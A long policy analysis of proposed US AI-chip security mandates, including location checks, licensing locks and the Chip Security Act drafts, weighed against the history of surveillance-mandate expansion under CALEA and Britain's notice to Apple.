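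Twenty security researchers, including Matt Blaze and Susan Landau, published a warning against the plan that May. Many of the newer services had no central switch to tap, so developers would have had to build the wiretap function into software on users' computers. Edward Snowden's leaks began weeks later, and the administration never sent Congress a bill. In October 2015, James Comey told senators that the administration would not seek legislation for the time being. Senators Richard Burr and Dianne Feinstein circulated a draft bill in 2016 that would have required companies to hand over readable data under a court order, but they never formally introduced it.

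CALEA has had one major expansion, and carriers still do not have to decrypt what customers encrypt themselves. In January 2025 the FCC interpreted the Act as imposing a broad cybersecurity duty, but that interpretation lasted only ten months. This record is mixed evidence for the claim that access mandates always expand. An agency was able to make the major expansion alone under a clause that Congress had already passed, while later attempts that needed a new law failed.

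### Britain's notice to Apple

British ministers could demand access to encrypted backups under an existing law, the Investigatory Powers Act 2016. The Act lets the Home Secretary serve a "technical capability notice" on a communications company, with the approval of a judicial commissioner. The notice can require the company to maintain the ability to remove encryption that the company itself applied. The company is not allowed to reveal that it has received one.

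In February 2025 the Washington Post reported that Apple had received such a notice the month before. The main target was Advanced Data Protection, an optional setting that encrypts iCloud backups so that even Apple cannot read them. The demand reportedly covered users worldwide. Apple stopped offering the setting to new British users instead of weakening it, and challenged the notice before a tribunal. In August Tulsi Gabbard, then the US director of national intelligence, said Britain had agreed to drop the demand. But the Financial Times reported on 1 October that the Home Office had issued a second notice in September, limited to British users. The government does not confirm or deny such notices, so most of this account comes from press reports.

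In December 2015, Apple told the parliamentary committee examining the bill that the power could weaken encryption. Parliament had not voted on whether to break Advanced Data Protection, which did not exist until 2022, but the power it approved was general enough to cover it. In 2024, Parliament strengthened the Act by letting ministers require companies to give them advance notice of changes that could reduce the government's access.

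The British case is a better guide than CALEA to what can happen when a law gives officials a general power and leaves the details until later. American pressure seems to have narrowed the notice, but only after Apple had removed the feature.

### How the Chip Security Act changed

The Chip Security Act contains a power to add requirements later, although the scope of that power has varied between drafts. AGORA's *Chip Security Act 2025* (2025) archives the House bill as Bill Huizenga and his co-sponsors introduced it on 15 May 2025. That version would have required the Commerce Secretary to study two kinds of additional mechanism that went well beyond location: "workload verification", which means checking what sort of computation a chip is doing, and ways to modify the functionality of illegally acquired chips.

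The House Rules Committee's *Chip Security Act* (2025), a marked-up draft dated 15 July, removes both studies and adds the clause about kill switches. The next draft, Huizenga's *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–8* (2025), was still unfinished at the end of August. Someone had typed a question beside the provision for a record of exported chips: "What is the record that is required to be maintained?"

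| Provision | House bill, May 2025 | Draft, August 2025 | Amendment, June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deadline for the basic requirement | 180 days | One year | One year |
| Study of workload checks and of altering smuggled chips | Yes | No | No |
| Grounds for adding mechanisms | Include any national security or foreign policy objective the Secretary considers appropriate | The same | Mainly compliance, detecting diversion, smuggling networks and US technology leadership |
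| If the Secretary finds a suitable addition | Must require it | Must require it | May require it |
| Latest date for requiring an addition | About three years after enactment | About four years | About seven years |
| Who must supply information for the record | Holders of export licences or other authorisations | Holders of export licences or other authorisations | Anyone involved in designing, making, selling, guarding, distributing or exporting the chips |
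| Clause on kill switches | No | Yes | Yes |

The last dates come from adding up the deadlines in each text. In June 2026 Huizenga proposed an assessment within two years of enactment and another in each of the following three years. The Secretary would have two years after each assessment to act on it. The earlier texts also included yearly reviews of new mechanisms, but the power to require additions depended on a single assessment.

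The bill became milder overall. It lost its most intrusive studies and its most open-ended purpose, and additions became optional. Industry objections may explain much of this, since the later drafts also added the waiver for competitiveness and limited the requirements to data-centre products. But the record of each chip's location and current user was in the bill from the start, and the duty to supply information for it now covers many more people, so a company that guards a data centre could have to provide details of whose chips are inside.

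Negotiators had not released the final text by 4 December. Eastland described it as requiring either location tracking or inventory monitoring, which matches the choice of methods in the June amendment. Her sources said the changes were minimal, which suggests that the provision for additions survived, but even one changed word, such as "may" instead of "shall", would matter a good deal.

### What the Secretary could add

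Under the June text, the Secretary could require "enhanced chip security mechanisms" in chips at the time of export. Each assessment would first have to address what a proposed mechanism would cost, whether it would slow the chip or introduce vulnerabilities, and how much someone would have to spend to defeat it on a large scale. These are some of the questions security experts had asked about key escrow. The Secretary would also have to consult the public and give priority to reducing confidentiality and cybersecurity risks.

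It is hard to say whether a licensing lock could count as an enhancement. Supporters of the bill can argue from its wording that it could not, because an enhancement must improve the mechanisms that check for diversion, and stopping a chip does not help to locate it. The kill-switch clause is also a sign that Congress did not want a licensing lock.

Critics can answer that the clause does not forbid a licensing lock. The same assessment must consider "any other method" the Secretary thinks appropriate for preventing unauthorised use, which is the purpose of such a lock. A lock could also improve a location check by penalising owners who ignore the check, as CNAS suggested in 2024.

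The critics' reading is strained but possible. A Secretary who wanted a lock would probably have to present it as a way to make owners answer location checks, and would face objections during the consultation. A data-centre company that challenged the Secretary in court for going too far would probably have a harder time than the universities did in 2006, because the June text applies a section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that exempts most export-control decisions from the usual judicial review of agencies.

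When the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed the Chip Security Act in March 2026, a release from the House's China committee listed the study of further safeguards among the bill's main provisions, according to Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling*. Members who vote for the bill will therefore know that more requirements could follow, but not which ones.

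### From where a chip is to who uses it

Under the June text, monitoring could also grow as restrictions on chip access tighten. The basic requirement is to verify whether someone has illegally diverted a chip, but the Secretary's first report must identify ways to tell whether a chip has been "illegally diverted or accessed". The Commerce Department has since made more kinds of access illegal.

The US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which enforces export controls, released its rule on renting chips abroad in November 2026. Under the rule, an exporter needs a licence to send chips to any foreign data centre that it knows will provide more than a set amount of computing power to companies based in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo, such as China. The threshold is 12 million units of "total processing performance", the government's measure of chip capability. That is roughly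 750 of Nvidia's H100 chips, according to a TechCrunch estimate quoted in The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). At $30,000 a chip, they would cost about $22.5 million.

The rule also applies to chips that are already installed. If a data centre in Malaysia starts renting enough capacity to a Chinese customer, the change of use counts as a transfer that needs permission, even if no chip has moved. The National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that exporters are expected to keep records of how data centres check their customers, including who owns them. An operator that already supplies large amounts of computing power to Chinese customers has 90 days to get a licence. Recommendation systems run by retailers and social media companies are exempt.

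BIS's restriction of remote access resembles the FCC's move in 2005. According to the law firm WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), BIS used to advise companies that providing computing power was not subject to its rules, because the provider did not ship anything to the user. BIS had also supported the Remote Access Security Act, which would have given it power over such services. The bill did not become law, and BIS issued the rule anyway. WilmerHale considers it unclear whether BIS has the authority for all of the rule.

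BIS (2026) presents the rule as closing a gap by bringing protections on remote access closer to the existing controls on physical shipments. That description is fair, since a Chinese laboratory can train the same model on a rented chip as on a smuggled one. Congress may soon settle part of the argument over authority, because the AI Overwatch Act, another bill in the defence package, also deals with remote access by Chinese companies.

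The same document narrowed other controls by formally cancelling a Biden-era rule that would have required licences for advanced chips worldwide and a related control on the trained parameters of the most capable models, as Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) notes. This concession was smaller than it looks because the government had never enforced the old rule, as BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) acknowledges, and because, according to WilmerHale, that rule let companies export more than twice the new threshold without a licence.

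The remote-access rule relies on paperwork and questions to customers and doesn't require any function inside a chip. A location check cannot detect violations of the rule, because the chip may be where it should be. If the paperwork proves easy to forge, officials will have a reason to ask for mechanisms that identify a chip's users or the work it is doing. That would bring back the workload checks that the bill's sponsors dropped in 2025, which could reveal much more about an honest customer's business than a location check does.

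Infobae reports that Nvidia introduced its Fleet Intelligence software in December 2025 as a way for customers to monitor their chips' performance, and would not say whether it could be used against smuggling. A year later, it had become an audit tool that foreign neoclouds must use. No law required this, but Nvidia announced the requirement days before its chief executive was due to answer senators' questions about export controls, according to the news agency IANS.

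### Foster's operating licences

Bill Foster's plan for operating licences would go furthest, because the Chip Security Act would let officials find a diverted chip but not disable it, as Infobae notes.

Foster's party will be in a better position to advance the idea. The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026) reported that the Democratic leader, Hakeem Jeffries, was poised to become Speaker of the House on 3 January. A licensing bill would still need the President's signature, and in November the Trump administration had not endorsed even the three chip bills already before Congress. Foster has not published a text, so it is unclear how long a licence would last, who would sign it, or whether it would apply to chips already in use.

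The plan supports the critics' prediction that location checks would lead to something stronger, but it is poor evidence of function creep, because Foster was openly preparing both measures in May 2025 and intends to ask Congress for the second.

### Telling function creep from an update

Every mandate for a technical product needs updates. Stolen keys have to be replaced, and a list of controlled chips goes out of date whenever Nvidia releases a new one. These updates keep a mechanism doing the job the legislature approved it for, while function creep changes that job.

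The clearest sign of function creep is a new purpose that no legislature has approved. The Commerce Department would be serving the Act's purpose if it used its record of chip owners to catch smugglers. Using the record to help American companies find their competitors' customers, or to pressure a country in a tariff dispute, would be function creep even if the software stayed the same. Another sign is a new kind of power over the user, which is more serious when officials can acquire it without a vote.

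| Change | Who decides | Same purpose? | New kind of power over users? |
|---|---|---|---|
| CALEA extended to broadband | The FCC, upheld in court | Yes | No, wiretaps on a new service |
| British notice to Apple | A minister, in secret | Yes | Yes, access to backups that Apple could not read |
| Fleet Intelligence used for audits | Nvidia | No, from maintenance to export control | No |
| Remote-access rule | The Commerce Department | Broadly | Yes, over whom data centres may serve |
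| Enhanced chip mechanisms | The Secretary, if the Act passes | Depends on the mechanism | Possibly |
| Operating licences | Congress, if Foster's bill passes | Yes | Yes, stopping a chip |

By these tests, Fleet Intelligence's purpose has changed the most, but it can still only report. The British notice and the American remote-access rule are more troubling, because officials gained a new power by interpreting or applying an old law. Neither is a clear-cut case, though, since Parliament had granted the British power in broad terms and the American rule serves the same aim as the controls it extends.

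Six examples cannot show how often mandates grow, especially since people tend to study the ones that did. They also leave out the worry that a series of lawful steps could produce a system that the members of Congress who approved the first step would have rejected. Congress might approve location checks in one year, a record of users in another and licences in a third. Supporters can reply that each vote is a chance to stop, as when the plans for messaging services failed.

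How readily a mandate widens depends largely on whether one step makes the next easier. CALEA's first stage did little to help the FBI wiretap the internet, because wiretap software for telephone switches did not work on broadband networks and companies had to install new equipment. Chip controls would build on one another more easily. A location scheme needs a key in each chip, a register of owners, and firmware that responds to the server. A licensing scheme could use all three, and for chips that can run a design like Petrie's, the lock itself might be a firmware update. Owners of chips already in use could refuse to install that update, but new chips would come with it installed.

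## Design choices that would answer the critique

British officials once tried to meet objections like the critics' by agreeing on principles before anyone chose a design. Levy and Robinson (2018), in *Principles for a More Informed Exceptional Access Debate*, proposed six rules for police access to encrypted messages and phones. Both men held senior technical posts at GCHQ. Their rules were roughly these:

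1. Officials should seek access only when they have a legitimate need and legal authority, and no less intrusive method would do.
2. Investigators have to keep up with technology.
3. They cannot expect to get in every time.
4. Governments should not have unfettered access to users' data.
5. Access should not fundamentally change the trust between a company and its users.
6. Transparency is essential.

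Levy and Robinson called government-controlled global key escrow "catastrophically dumb". They wanted a person at the company to take part in every request, outside experts to review any design, and probably some form of public audit.

Levy and Robinson gave the example of a messaging company silently adding the police to a chat as an extra participant. The target's app would not show the usual notice that someone had joined. The messages would still be end-to-end encrypted, with the police as an additional endpoint. They thought this was no more intrusive than an ordinary wiretap.

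Critics accepted GCHQ's principles but rejected its example proposal. In *Exceptional Access*, Landau (2018) praised the principles but argued that people use end-to-end encryption precisely to keep out a silent listener. She added that changing how the app agrees on keys would make it more complex and error-prone. In *Evaluating the GCHQ Exceptional Access Proposal*, Schneier (2019) objected that a back door aimed at one suspect could be used against anybody. In May 2019, a coalition of 47 signatories, including Apple, Google and Microsoft according to SecurityWeek, endorsed all six principles in an *Open Letter to GCHQ* (2019). They said the proposal violated the principles on trust and transparency, and that every user would have to run the altered software, so one mistake could expose them all. Levy welcomed the response and described the proposal as hypothetical.

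Agreeing on the wording of the principles was therefore not enough. The two sides still disagreed about whether hiding a notification was a fundamental change, and nobody had said how to measure that or who would decide. The Chip Security Act has a similar gap. Huizenga's June 2026 text says that nothing in it directs the Commerce Secretary to require a mechanism that would "meaningfully undermine the cybersecurity" of a chip, but it does not define "meaningfully".

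In 2019, the Carnegie Endowment's working group suggested a better approach, testing proposals against practical threat scenarios as well as principles. For AI chips, the tests might include whether a design copes with a stolen licensing key, a licensing office that cannot operate for a month, and a decoy computer that holds a chip's private key.

### Reuse, publication and paid attacks

The simplest answer to the complexity objection is to add very little to existing systems. A location check can reuse the chips' existing attestation, and the Center for AI Safety Action Fund argues that adding location to the reports chips already send would require minimal technical change. However, the check inherits any flaws in that attestation.

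Publishing the full specification lets outsiders look for mistakes. Landau traces the case for publication to 1883, when cryptographers adopted the rule that a system should stay secure even if the enemy knows everything about it except the key. Openness also helps companies answer false alarms. When *The Guardian* wrongly reported a back door in WhatsApp in 2017, experts could correct the story quickly because the company had published a technical description of its system. Smugglers could read the specification too, but a scheme that works only if they don't understand it is unlikely to last.

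Outside experts should also be paid to attack a working system before the law requires its use. Baker and colleagues suggest pilot programmes and organised attacks, perhaps through a contest run by NIST. NIST began a similar contest in 1997, when it invited the world's cryptographers to propose a replacement for DES and to attack one another's designs. In 2000 it chose a Belgian cipher that is still widely used.

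That contest took more than three years, while Huizenga's text gives the Secretary one year to finish the rules. The text requires an estimate of what large-scale cheating would cost, but only for later "enhancements", not for the first mechanism. Requiring it in the first report too would be an easy improvement.

The chip industry's trade associations say location checks need validation "at a global deployment scale" before any mandate. The Action Fund calls this a Catch-22, since nobody can test a system at that scale without deploying it. The Fund is right that the demand is circular, but the industry's worry is reasonable. The cryptographer Jon Callas made the same point about the GCHQ proposal in an essay for the ACLU, writing that having the idea is the easy part and that the problems multiply on the way to a deployed product. A staged start would meet both concerns. Since the requirements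 can vary by company, the Secretary could begin with a few exporters and extend the scheme once it had withstood attacks.

### Splitting authority among several holders

The most effective way to reduce the danger of concentrated targets is to avoid creating any secret that can disable chips. Another way is to give each chip its own key, which requires the manufacturer to keep an accurate register of keys.

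The third design choice is to split authority among regulators, as Petrie proposed for licences. Each regulator can sign with its own key and the chip can count the signatures, so unlike escrow agents, the regulators would never have to combine pieces of a key.

Suppose five regulators hold keys, any three can issue a licence, and each has a 5% chance of losing its key to a thief over some period. The thief needs at least three keys, so the probability of forgery is

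10 × 0.05³ × 0.95² + 5 × 0.05⁴ × 0.95 + 0.05⁵ ≈ 0.00116

or about 0.12%. That is about a fortieth of the risk with a single regulator. Requiring still more signatures would make forgery rarer, but it would also make it easier for an accident to halt the scheme. If each office is also out of action 5% of the time, the choice looks like this:

| Signatures required, out of five | Chance that a thief can forge a licence | Chance that the regulators cannot issue one |
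|---|---|---|
| 1 | 22.6% | 0.00003% |
| 3 | 0.12% | 0.12% |
| 4 | 0.003% | 2.3% |
| 5 | 0.00003% | 22.6% |

These figures hold only if the failures are independent. A single flaw could expose all five keys at once, for example a fault in signing software that every office bought from the same supplier. If there is a 1% chance of such a flaw, the risk of forgery with three signatures rises from 0.12% to about 1.1%, and adding more holders barely reduces it.

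Making the offices truly independent would be expensive, because they would need different equipment, suppliers and staff. Preferably they would also be under different governments, but if the five were in five countries, three foreign governments could license a chip that the United States wanted to stop, or refuse one that it wanted to allow. Baker and colleagues nevertheless recommend requiring several parties to approve any enforcement action, to guard against abuse as well as theft.

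### Visible data, shared control and expiry dates

Owners are more likely to trust a mechanism they can watch. Nvidia partly allows this by publishing the code of the Fleet Intelligence program that runs on the customer's server. A stricter rule would let owners record every message that leaves their machines and compare it with the specification. This would add little risk for a location check, because the reply contains little that a smuggler could use.

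Foreign governments may want more than a view of the data. FlexHEG would let them inspect the hardware and share control over its rules, and the baseline rules that Petrie and colleagues describe would irrevocably allow some workloads. These features would address foreign distrust better than any promise from the US government, but the hardware is years away, and American officials would have to give up the power to act alone.

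Laws can also limit what officials do with the data, whose uses are already multiplying. eTeknix's *NVIDIA Requires Cloud AI Providers to Reveal GPU Locations* cites the new remote-access rules as a main reason Nvidia made Fleet Intelligence compulsory for foreign neoclouds. A statute could restrict location records to diversion cases and make officials publish how many checks failed, how many failures were false alarms and how many led to inspections. Levy and Robinson had a similar audit in mind for police access. Smugglers could learn something about their chances from the figures, but Congress would also get its first real evidence of whether the scheme works.

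An expiry date would force Congress to look at that evidence. Huizenga's text has none, so the basic requirement would continue indefinitely. But expiry dates are a modest safeguard. Section 702, the American law behind the PRISM programme, has always had one, and Congress still widened the range of companies that must help with surveillance when it renewed the law in 2024.

### Treating a failed check as a reason to look

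No design will stop every smuggler, and legitimate chips will sometimes fail a check, so a sensible scheme treats a failure as a reason to investigate, not as proof of smuggling. Suppose a million chips are abroad, 5,000 of them have been smuggled into China, and none of those 5,000 responds to the server. If 1% of the other 995,000 also fail to respond in a given month because of faults or maintenance, 9,950 legitimate chips will fail the check along with the 5,000 smuggled ones. A system that automatically disabled every chip that failed would disable about two legitimate chips for every smuggled one.

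Investigators could do better by looking for patterns, such as several hundred chips from one buyer that stop reporting in the same week, but this requires staff. Avellar and Grunewald report that the administration requested $450 million for BIS for fiscal year 2027, and they think even this would not fully close its resource gap.

The mechanism should also fail safely, meaning that an honest owner's chips keep running when something goes wrong. A location check does this naturally. A licensing lock could have a grace period that lets a chip run for another 30 days after its licence expires, but a smuggled chip would get the same 30 days. Lengthening the grace period makes the lock safer for honest owners such as hospitals but less useful against smugglers. No engineering removes this conflict, because an offline chip has no way to distinguish a licence delayed by a failure at the licensing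 office from one withheld because the owner is a criminal.

### Location checks and licensing locks compared

The table applies these measures to a location check that times the chip's replies and to a licensing lock like the one Petrie proposed in 2024.

| Measure | Location check | Licensing lock |
|---|---|---|
| Reuses existing functions | Mostly | Partly: it needs a usage counter and scarce secure memory |
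| Has a published specification | Research designs are public, but Nvidia's cloud service is not open | Petrie's design is public |
| Has survived paid outside attacks | No public test of a full system | No public test of a full system |
| Holds no secret that can disable chips | Yes, if failing has no automatic penalty | No: whoever controls the licences can withhold them |
| Limits what one stolen chip key exposes | Yes, with a key for each chip | The chip needs no secret, and each licence names one chip |
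| Splits authority | Possible: different bodies could run the landmark servers | Possible: several regulators could sign |
| Lets owners see and test it | Yes | Owners can read a licence but cannot make the regulator renew it |
| Lets other governments share control | Possible, but the June 2026 text does not require it | Possible, but it weakens American control |
| Has an expiry date in law | Not in the June 2026 text | Foster has not published a bill |
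| Triggers an inspection instead of a penalty | Yes | No: the chip stops by itself |
| Fails safely | Yes | Only with a grace period, which smugglers also get |

The location check does well on design, and Congress or the Commerce Department could fill most of its gaps. It also satisfies Levy and Robinson's rule about trust fairly easily, since chips already prove their identity and report on their condition. The main open questions are how many smuggled chips it would find, how many owners would extract a key to fool it, and whether BIS would follow up on failed checks. The register of locations would also remain a target.

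The licensing lock has deeper problems. Engineers can split its keys, publish its code and test it, but its purpose is to stop a chip without the owner's agreement, so it cannot meet the two measures that protect owners most. It would also strain the rule that a person should take part in every request, because an office issuing five million licences a year could not consider each one seriously. In practice, software would decide and officials would handle the disputes. Supporters of the lock still have to explain who could refuse a licence, on what grounds, how quickly an owner could appeal, and who would pay for the damage if a refusal was a mistake. A legislature would have to settle these questions, since they cannot be resolved by improving the chip.

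Unlike a location check, a lock can stop a smuggler from using a chip that inspectors will never reach. Whether this is worth the added risk depends on how much harm a smuggled chip does, which is a judgement about AI and China more than about security engineering.

### Inspections, informers and customer checks

CSIS asks whether technical controls inside chips can replace enforcement by institutions. A location check cannot, because it only produces a list of chips to ask about. The older methods also avoid two of the critics' objections, because they add no code to the chip and create no key that could disable it.

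Inspections need the least preparation. Scher and Thiergart note that inspectors could start immediately by counting the chips in a data centre and installing cameras to make sure none are removed. But inspections cost money, need the cooperation of the owner and usually of the host country, and reveal more about a business than a timed reply does.

Rewards for informers could extend BIS's reach. The Stop Stealing Our Chips Act, which the Senate passed in May 2026 and sent to the House, would pay informers 10% to 30% of the fines collected when their original information leads to a successful case, according to Mangalorean's *Chips smuggling bill clears US Senate*. BIS would have to open an investigation within 60 days of a credible report, and employers could not punish the person who made it.

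An informer can reveal what a location check misses, such as a false shipping label or a stolen key. Baker and colleagues consider such programmes relatively simple and ready to use, but say their effectiveness depends on how many accomplices there are and how loyal. A large data centre needs many workers, any of whom might inform, while a small smuggling ring may consist of a few relatives. The reward also depends on BIS collecting a fine, and it may never collect one from a shell company that has disappeared. An American ban on retaliation offers little protection to a warehouse worker in Malaysia.

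Customer checks are meant to prevent the sale itself. Avellar and Grunewald recommend software that searches company filings for hidden owners, although it cannot show what a buyer does with the chips afterwards. Recent cases suggest that finding warning signs is not enough. Nvidia says that by the summer of 2025 it had put the Singaporean company Megaspeed on a list of firms it would not deal with. A New York Times investigation, carried in The Business Times as *Nvidia ignored warning signs as Chinese chip smuggling fears rose*, found from shipping records that over $800 million of technology containing Nvidia chips reached Megaspeed in the following eight months. About three dozen of Nvidia's 42,000 employees worked on export compliance. Infobae reports that Megaspeed, which is under criminal investigation, says it follows the export rules.

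Tom's Hardware's *Two Californian Nvidia AI chip customers are really Chinese-owned*, citing CBS News, reports that another buyer, the Californian company Airvres, shared the name Inspur with its Chinese parent but changed it after the US government blacklisted Inspur-related firms in March 2023. Airvres reportedly went on to export at least $5.6 billion of chips to South-East Asia, and Nvidia listed it as an "elite" partner. A basic ownership search should have found its connection to Inspur.

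In both cases the company responsible for checking the customer also profited from the sale. Independent auditors would have less reason to overlook a bad answer, especially if BIS accredited them and could withdraw their accreditation. Avellar and Grunewald support this, but no accreditation system exists yet. Location checks have the same conflict of interest, because Nvidia currently both sells the chips and runs the service that reports where they are.
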